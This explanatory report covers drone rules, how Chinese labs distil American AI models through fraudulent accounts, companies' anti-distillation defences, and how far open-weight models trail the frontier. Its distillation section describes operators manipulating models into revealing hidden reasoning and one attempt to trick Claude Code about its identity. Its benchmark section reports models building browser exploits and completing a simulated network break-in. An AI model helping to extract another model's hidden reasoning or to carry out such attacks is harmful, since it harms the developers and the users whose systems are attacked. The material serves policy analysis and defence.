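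The 62% probably overstates the share of silent drones, because some owners seem to have entered the airframe number instead of the Remote ID number, and the search left out the separate register that most small drones use. The 0.4% still means that requiring customers to buy and register an extra part achieved almost nothing in this group. Rupprecht Law wants the FAA to check the manufacturer before approving the aircraft. DJI's no-fly zones, like a built-in transmitter, had the advantage of requiring no action from the owner.

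Remote ID also works only if someone monitors the signals. GAO found that local police forces knew little about it, DroneLife reported. In January 2026 the FAA documented a tool that lets authorized users look up a drone's registration, according to GAO. The FAA does punish pilots it can identify. It announced that in 2025 it took action against the licences of eight pilots, including one who had flown in restricted airspace near President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, and fined another operator $14,790 for flying near a stadium during the 2023 Super Bowl.

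Remote ID therefore replaces only part of what DJI gave up. It can help the police find the pilot after a drone has crossed a runway, but it won't stop the drone from crossing. However, it also applies to DJI's competitors, and DJI cannot lawfully remove it in a software update.

### American limits on foreign drones

The US government's largest step has been to shut new foreign drone models out of the market. Devices that transmit by radio need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they go on sale. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk, which stops new models from getting approval. Models approved earlier can stay on sale, and owners can keep flying the drones they have.

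The official reasons mix safety with industrial policy. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the findings of a group of security agencies, which warned of spying, data theft and attacks on crowds at the World Cup and the Olympics. They noted that cheap commercial drones had already killed many people in Ukraine and Gaza, and wrote that drones "must be produced in the United States" so that American industry could meet wartime demand.

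The exemptions show that concern about where drones are made has shaped the policy more than concern about misuse. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), a drone is exempt from the ban until 2028 if the Pentagon has cleared it for its own purchases, or if American workers assemble it and at least 65% of its components by value are American. A foreign maker can get an exemption with no end date after committing to move production to the United States. The fact sheet mentions no exemption for drones with geofencing or any other limit on misuse, but it highlights the more than $4 billion that has flowed to American drone companies and related producers. The FCC has also begun to revoke two approvals held by Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

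In July 2026 the FCC proposed banning imports and sales of foreign drones it had already approved if they have "military-grade" features. These include thermal cameras, laser-based distance sensing, swarming, docking stations and a weight of 55 pounds or more. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) lists three popular DJI models that would leave the market: the Air 3S, Avata 360 and Mini 5 Pro. Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, pointed out that thermal cameras are among search-and-rescue teams' best tools. Even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, has not fully endorsed the proposal, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. The proposal was still pending on 1 December.

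The list of dangerous features would leave American-made drones with the same features on sale, and federal agencies could keep buying the foreign ones. It would not stop a criminal from using an American drone or one built from parts. On the whole, the restrictions do much more for domestic supply and protection against foreign interference than for safe flying.

The worry about interference is reasonable. The security agencies warned that a foreign manufacturer could disable drones "at will via software updates". DJI used similar updates to send its customers new no-fly maps, and later to turn the no-fly zones into warnings. A maker that can add a safeguard to drones it has already sold can also remove it or ground the whole fleet, and American officials don't trust a Chinese company with that power.

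DJI is contesting two US government listings in court. It challenged the Covered List decision in February 2026, and the FCC asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley. In a separate case over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, an appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments in August, McNabb reports. It accepted the fourth because the government had blacked out its entire public explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The court sent that question back to a lower court, and DJI remains on the Pentagon's list.

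## How AI models are copied by distillation

A company that distils an AI model needs thousands or millions of answers from that model, so the model's owner can try to cut off the supply. DJI has no such option against an army that builds attack drones from hobby parts and needs nothing from it. The more followers rely on distillation for their progress, the more cutting off the supply would delay them, and the longer the leader's pledges would stay useful. American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much they rely on it, and nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has the data to settle the question.

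### From a teacher's answers to a student's weights

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. A distiller first chooses a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and collects tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers. It then filters the answers, for example by removing duplicates, testing any code, and discarding solutions with wrong results. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each task.

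Distillation can use small amounts of data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The project appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

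The Shanghai researchers trained on sampled answers, meaning the text the teacher produced. A student can learn more from each answer if the distiller also has the teacher's full output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a teacher continuing the sentence "The bridge collapsed because of" gives "corrosion" 60%, "overloading" 30% and "flooding" 8%. A sampled answer might contain only "corrosion". The full probabilities also show that overloading was half as likely as corrosion, and flooding much less likely.

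In training on a sampled answer, the student's error at each token is

−log *q*(*w*),

where *w* is the token the teacher wrote and *q*(*w*) is the probability the student gave it. With the full probabilities, the error is

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary, where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for that token. If the teacher answered the same prompt again and again, the average of the first error would approach the second. A distiller who has only sampled answers can therefore get much the same lesson, but needs far more of them.

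Commercial services normally return text, with at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so anyone copying a private model has to ask it many questions and rely on sampled answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate all its probabilities. Training a student on the teacher's full probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

A student model learns more from answers that include the teacher model's reasoning, because they also show how to reach the result. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already given.

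A teacher model can also write the student's training tasks. Hard, varied problems are scarce, so a distiller may ask the teacher for tens of thousands of them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this use and two others, cleaning training data and grading the student's work.

Grading matters most in reinforcement learning, where the student model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces whatever scored well. Simple arithmetic is easy to check, but judging whether a whole program still has all its features after being translated into another programming language takes a very capable model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against written rubrics. Because a student trained this way learns from its own attempts, it could in principle surpass its teacher on tasks where judging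 a solution is easier than finding one.

### Why distillation is cheap and what it leaves out

Original research is expensive partly because so much of it fails. The teacher's owner has already paid for the failed experiments, the specialists who wrote hard problems and the computing time used to solve them, while the distiller pays only for answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it as often as it likes. The teacher also runs on American computers, so a Chinese developer short of advanced chips can save its own for training. CNAS adds that China has fewer companies selling expert-written training data, which makes answers from a strong model more valuable there.

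Distillation still requires a capable base model and a lot of computing power to train it. The student learns only the behaviour that the distiller thought to ask for, and a smaller student may be unable to learn everything the teacher can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

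Choosing what to copy also lets the distiller control the student's character. DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thought was meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects. A distiller can likewise leave out the teacher's refusals, though followers' models would have to be tested to find out whether they do.

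Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued that distilled abilities rest on "fragile foundations" and may not last as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. This is half right, because better defences could prevent future distillation, but a model that has already been trained this way keeps its abilities even after the original model's owner closes the accounts used to copy it.

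### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's February account of three campaigns remains the most detailed public evidence from a company. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, divided very unevenly:

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four-fifths | coding and the use of software tools |
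| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics |

The companies got round Anthropic's refusal to sell in China by using resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary traffic. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through network addresses and the data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

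CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1, its reasoning model, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times larger. DeepSeek also had far less than a third. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained between one and four billion tokens, less than the R1 set. The figures are strong evidence that MiniMax collected enough to matter, but weak evidence that Claude explains DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

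OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil its models, and in June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global. The White House made its first formal accusation in a memo by Kratsios on 23 April.

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' work. The agencies said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable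 5, and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model by mid-2026. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million cost for training its V3 model misleading because it left out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no figure of their own.

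Some of the advisory's details look careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but R1 was already available that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory's list of 18 models for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published itself. Both points suggest that the agencies counted any sign of an American model's output as part of a campaign, though neither disproves the general charge.

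They also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that being aware of it does not mean directing it, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state control in the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

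Three weeks later OpenAI described another campaign, which it had first observed in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing reasoning that it hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but published no hard evidence.

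Reuters' review, published in November, relies much less on the accusers' claims. Its reporters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into routine industrial use, and that companies were writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o draw up plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to teach a smaller model to organize such work.

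The documents are good evidence that Chinese developers routinely distil American models and see little reason to hide it. They are weaker evidence about the leading laboratories' largest models, since we can learn little from a published paper on a small Qwen model about how Moonshot built Kimi K3.

### How much distillation explains

A US official who knew of July talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

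China's Commerce Ministry was blunter after the September advisory. A spokesperson called distillation neutral, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened to respond if the United States used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

To measure how much distillation contributed to a Chinese model, someone would have to train the model twice, with and without the distilled data, and keep everything else the same. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this, because the Chinese developer holds the starting model and the rest of the training data, and the distilled data came from several American companies that can each see only their own part. Even with the starting model and all the data, the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not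 apply to next year's methods.

Comparing finished models does little to show whether one was distilled from another. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles. This could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or because companies with limited money work first on software, which customers pay for. Copying between followers makes the source even harder to identify, since a developer that never used Claude can train on an open-weight model that was trained on Claude's outputs.

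CNAS nevertheless thinks the effect is large. It argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they spent so much on distillation without a return. This is a fair reason to believe that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation is the main cause, because companies also spend heavily on things that give them a small edge. Epoch AI's limited experiments found meaningful gains on particular tests, which supports the more modest claim that distillation helps. The account from people close to Chinese developers is more believable for now, though they too have a reason to play down the copying.

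Both sides of the argument have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also wants limits on chip exports. The US government is trying to preserve a national lead. On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with the unauthorized taking of data. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and advertised its use of distillation, Caixin Global reports.

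Distillation is legal in itself, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, so unauthorized distillation may breach a contract. Opening accounts under false identities may also be a crime under American law. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, whether the answers can be trade secrets is a novel question. A Chinese specialist told Caixin that American companies preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

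Many people have also pointed out that American laboratories trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, responded to Anthropic's February report by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that the distillers used tens of thousands of false accounts, and that writers can sue an American company in an American court. The two sides did get their material differently, but that won't satisfy authors whose books both have used.

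### How companies try to stop it

A single request from a distiller usually looks ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic has built software to detect such patterns and accounts that act together, and shares warning signs with other AI labs and cloud companies.

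No company sees the whole pattern of requests, though, because a distiller can reach one model through several cloud services, some of which promise not to show customers' requests to the model's developer. CNAS found that companies also hesitate to share what they know for fear of breaking competition and privacy law, and it wants the government to issue guidance saying that this sharing is legal.

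Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened them for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, whose special access had attracted the most fraud. The checks are weak against resellers, who replaced banned accounts within hours.

Many American developers now hide the teacher model's reasoning, the most instructive part of its answer, and show customers only the result. This prevents customers from checking how the model reached its conclusion, and OpenAI's summer campaign showed that determined distillers could still get at the hidden text.

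A more subtle defence is to give answers that are correct but less useful for training another model. There are usually several good ways to solve a problem, so a provider could switch between them, shorten the reasoning or vary the style. Someone reading a single answer would hardly notice, but a model trained on thousands of them would have a less consistent method to imitate. Anthropic said in February that it was developing such defences, and the September advisory recommended using them against suspected distillers. The agencies had also found distillers testing the quality of the answers they received to detect these defences.

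The advisory recommends that companies keep the change secret from suspected distillers, who would otherwise look for a way round it. An honest customer who sends many similar requests could then pay for worse answers without ever finding out. Such secrecy can cause resentment. In June, three months before the advisory, Anthropic apologized for applying invisible safeguards to Claude Fable 5, and a spokesperson told Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. It switched to telling users whenever a safeguard sent their request to a weaker model. A company that keeps that policy can't fully follow the agencies' advice.

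Limits on computing power instead make it harder to train the student model. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia processors abroad that they could not import. The rule applies equally to companies that distil and those that do all their own research. It also adds to the pressure that made distillation attractive, since a developer with fewer chips has more reason to rely on someone else's model for work that needs a lot of computing power.

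Several analysts want the government to go further and punish the distillers. Just Security considers the companies' own defences a stopgap and proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and imposing financial sanctions if they continue. But listing does not appear to have stopped Z.ai, which has been on the list since January 2025 and, if the September advisory is right, went on to distil billions of tokens from American models. CNAS points out that the department does not treat answering a customer's questions over the internet as an export, so American companies may not have to refuse listed customers. A bill to identify and punish distillers passed a House committee unanimously in April.

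### Effects by December 2026

The companies' own figures suggest the newer defences work. OpenAI reported on 20 November that, in its internal tests, certain attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54% against GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said in October that, on preliminary evidence, distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data than before. Both companies' figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times). OpenAI tested against attacks it already knew about, and Anthropic can only estimate what undetected accounts collect, so the true reductions are probably smaller.

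There are signs of the effect in China as well. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). GLM-5.5 also has about three trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's current releases, and projects of that size often run late even without outside restrictions.

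On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on the existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, it supports the view that Chinese AI has progressed through engineering as well as copying.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. This forecast depends on access to chips, though it is sometimes described as a success for anti-distillation measures. The restrictions on chips and distillation arrived so close together that a longer gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 would not show which had caused it, or how much distillation had previously helped Chinese developers.

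Distillers have also changed which models they copy. According to 自由時報, Reuters reported on 26 November that Moonshot was finding it harder to get training data from OpenAI and Anthropic and had begun to distil models from Google and Meta. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes many Chinese companies rushing to extract abilities from the latest Gemini models. Like users blocked by a safeguard, distillers can switch to another product, so Anthropic's defences delay a follower much less if a comparable model is easier to copy.

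Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini in February and has since introduced several defences of its own, including ways to recognize models distilled from Gemini. Recognizing such models could help to prove a case, but only after the distillation has happened. Meta may have fewer defences. Reuters did not say which Meta models Moonshot was using, but if they include open-weight ones such as Muse Glimmer, Moonshot can run them on its own computers, where Meta can't check accounts or monitor requests.

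## How far cheap models trail the frontier

The new limits on distillation and chips may slow Chinese developers in 2027, but their models were already close behind the frontier. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best private ones. On tests with secret questions, the gap was closer to nine months.

### From test scores to months

To measure lead time, testers first have to put old and new models on one scale. A single test makes a poor scale, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and few models have taken every test. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a method based on item response theory, which comes from school examinations and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with odds of

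10^((*a* − *d*)/400) to 1.

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 91% chance (ten-to-one odds) if its ability is 400 points higher. CAISI can estimate ability from whichever tasks a model attempted, so it can compare models that took different tests.

The tester then finds the follower's score and the date when a private model first reached it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about level in overall ability with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. The lead was therefore 187 days, or about six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, so the lead was 131 days.

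The research firm SemiAnalysis found the same six-month gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 using different tests of software engineering, online research and office work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* themselves.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups have calculated how far cheap models trail the frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of overall ability, and Barry used a cyber version of it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British institute AISI has its own cyber tests. Raschka used an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

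| Estimate by | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | overall | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | overall | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Raschka | overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 |
| AISI | cyber | releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
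| AISI | cyber | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and treats a follower as level if it beats the older model in at least 5% of those runs. This is generous to followers. If Epoch AI had required the follower's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The difference from Gemini is well within the margin of error, so K2.6 probably counts as level with it.

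A six-month lag also fits better with the gap in points. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were eight points behind the frontier on average. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it gains eight points in about seven months.

The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is for 4 November, the day Moonshot published the weights, when the lag was shortest. Private models kept improving while K3.1 Pro stayed the same, so by 3 December it was 93 days behind. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period, including the long waits between releases, so its figure will nearly always be longer than a release-day figure, even with identical scores.

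The measured gap depends most on whether the test questions are secret. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks, and by eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with wholly or partly secret questions. The most likely reason is that the developers of trailing models train on material resembling the public tests, or on the questions themselves. Epoch AI therefore thinks its own estimate of the gap is probably too short. But testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score, so some of the extra gap may be due to hosting problems.

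CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern, with a much larger gap on a secret test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, it scored 75% against GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a secret test of rewriting a program in another language, it scored 42% against 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on public coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a secret one. PortBench may also be harder for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

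The two cyber estimates for 2026 mostly overlap. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether followers would soon match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Barry's estimate of six months after that jump is at the upper end of AISI's range.

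### Close on average, far behind on the hardest attacks

For safety pledges, a follower model's average performance matters less than its most dangerous capability. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, did very well on general tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that it could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, though they still preferred Fable for daily work. The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking ability the same month, with the American models' system-level safeguards off, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

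One of the tests was ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for 16 milestones, starting with reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. In CAISI's earlier round, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 41%. K3 earned its marks on the lower milestones and never ran code of the attacker's choice, which the best private models did on about half of the tasks.

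The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest private models did so six and seven times.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, so K3's reliability is still very uncertain. The success shows that the model could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might have staff watching for intruders.

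A model can be close on average and still this far behind on attacks because averages include tests that nearly every good model passes. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, in percent, show how uneven the gap is:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
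| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Neither model has much room to improve at school mathematics, so a test of it can't measure how much stronger Mythos Preview is. A simple average still gives that test as much weight as ExploitBench. Item response theory reduces the problem by accounting for difficulty, but a single ability score still hides a model's particular weaknesses.

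Long attacks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose every step of a 32-step attack is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 98.5% of steps would finish 62% of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 93% would finish only 10%. The two would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. Real steps vary in difficulty, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

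Followers also choose which skills to copy or train, and they gave hacking less attention until Z.ai worked on it for GLM-5.3. On 17 September, two months after K3's launch, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI's Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) then tested GLM-5.3 on a real browser, Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes security fixes before they reach users, and a careful reader can tell from a fix where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could have stolen a user's files and saved passwords just by getting the user to load a malicious web page.

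Firefox is a different target from V8, so this result can't be compared directly with K3's score on ExploitBench. Still, K3's failure to run attack code in July gave defenders very little reassurance about what open-weight models would do by the autumn. A developer that trails the frontier can close its widest gap in a single release if it decides to work on it.

### Unreleased models and the true lead

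Raschka measures the lag from when the public can first use a private model, but the company may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They assume that Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

Counting the time a company has a model before releasing it can change an estimate a lot. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5, whose score it matched. If Anthropic already had a model of that strength in mid-February, which is a guess, its real lead over Ergo was 289 days. Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it, so the gap in the companies' technical abilities was probably shorter than that.

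The date to count from depends on the pledge. A filter on a public model can't prevent misuse until the model is released, so the count starts at release. A promise to hold a model back matters as soon as the company could have sold the model. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview about two months before Fable 5 came out, so counting from Fable 5's release leaves out those two months of preparation.

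Epoch AI expects its estimates of the lag to be too short because leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Trailing companies also withhold models, but for less time in the known cases. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Moonshot promised K3's weights within 11 days of its launch.

### How falling prices widen access

Lead time ends when the first follower matches the leader, but that follower's model may still be too expensive or too large for most people to run. After that, price determines how quickly the ability spreads. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

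Some abilities have become cheap much faster than average. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold. The estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it may not hold for attacks on real software. If it did, a teenager could afford the Firefox attacks by the end of 2027.

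In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These figures are based on advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, so other users' costs may differ.

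The strongest models behind the frontier are not always so cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September cost 60% as much as the closed leader. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had reason to find a bigger discount. The large savings are mostly on older capabilities.

Low prices also make an unreliable model more useful. If K3's true success rate on the simulated break-in is one in ten, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Attackers can spread those attempts over many small companies, so that no single company sees many failures. Repetition helps much less with tasks the model never completes, such as running attack code in V8.

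A model's size matters as well as its price, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a server, and the server's owner can keep records and ban customers. People who run a model on a home computer avoid that oversight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. Epoch AI measured general ability, so the lag may be longer or shorter for long attacks. The finding suggests that a frontier ability takes months to reach people with servers and about a year to reach people with a good gaming computer.

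### Whether the gap was widening in late 2026

In June 2026 the founder of the AI company Doubleword fitted a straight line to two years of data from Artificial Analysis and projected that the gap between cheap models and the frontier would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, didn't believe it. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag barely changed over the whole period, staying just under five months. He thought coding had driven the trend in the overall index. The gap had not closed by 3 December, when Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a newer Artificial Analysis index.

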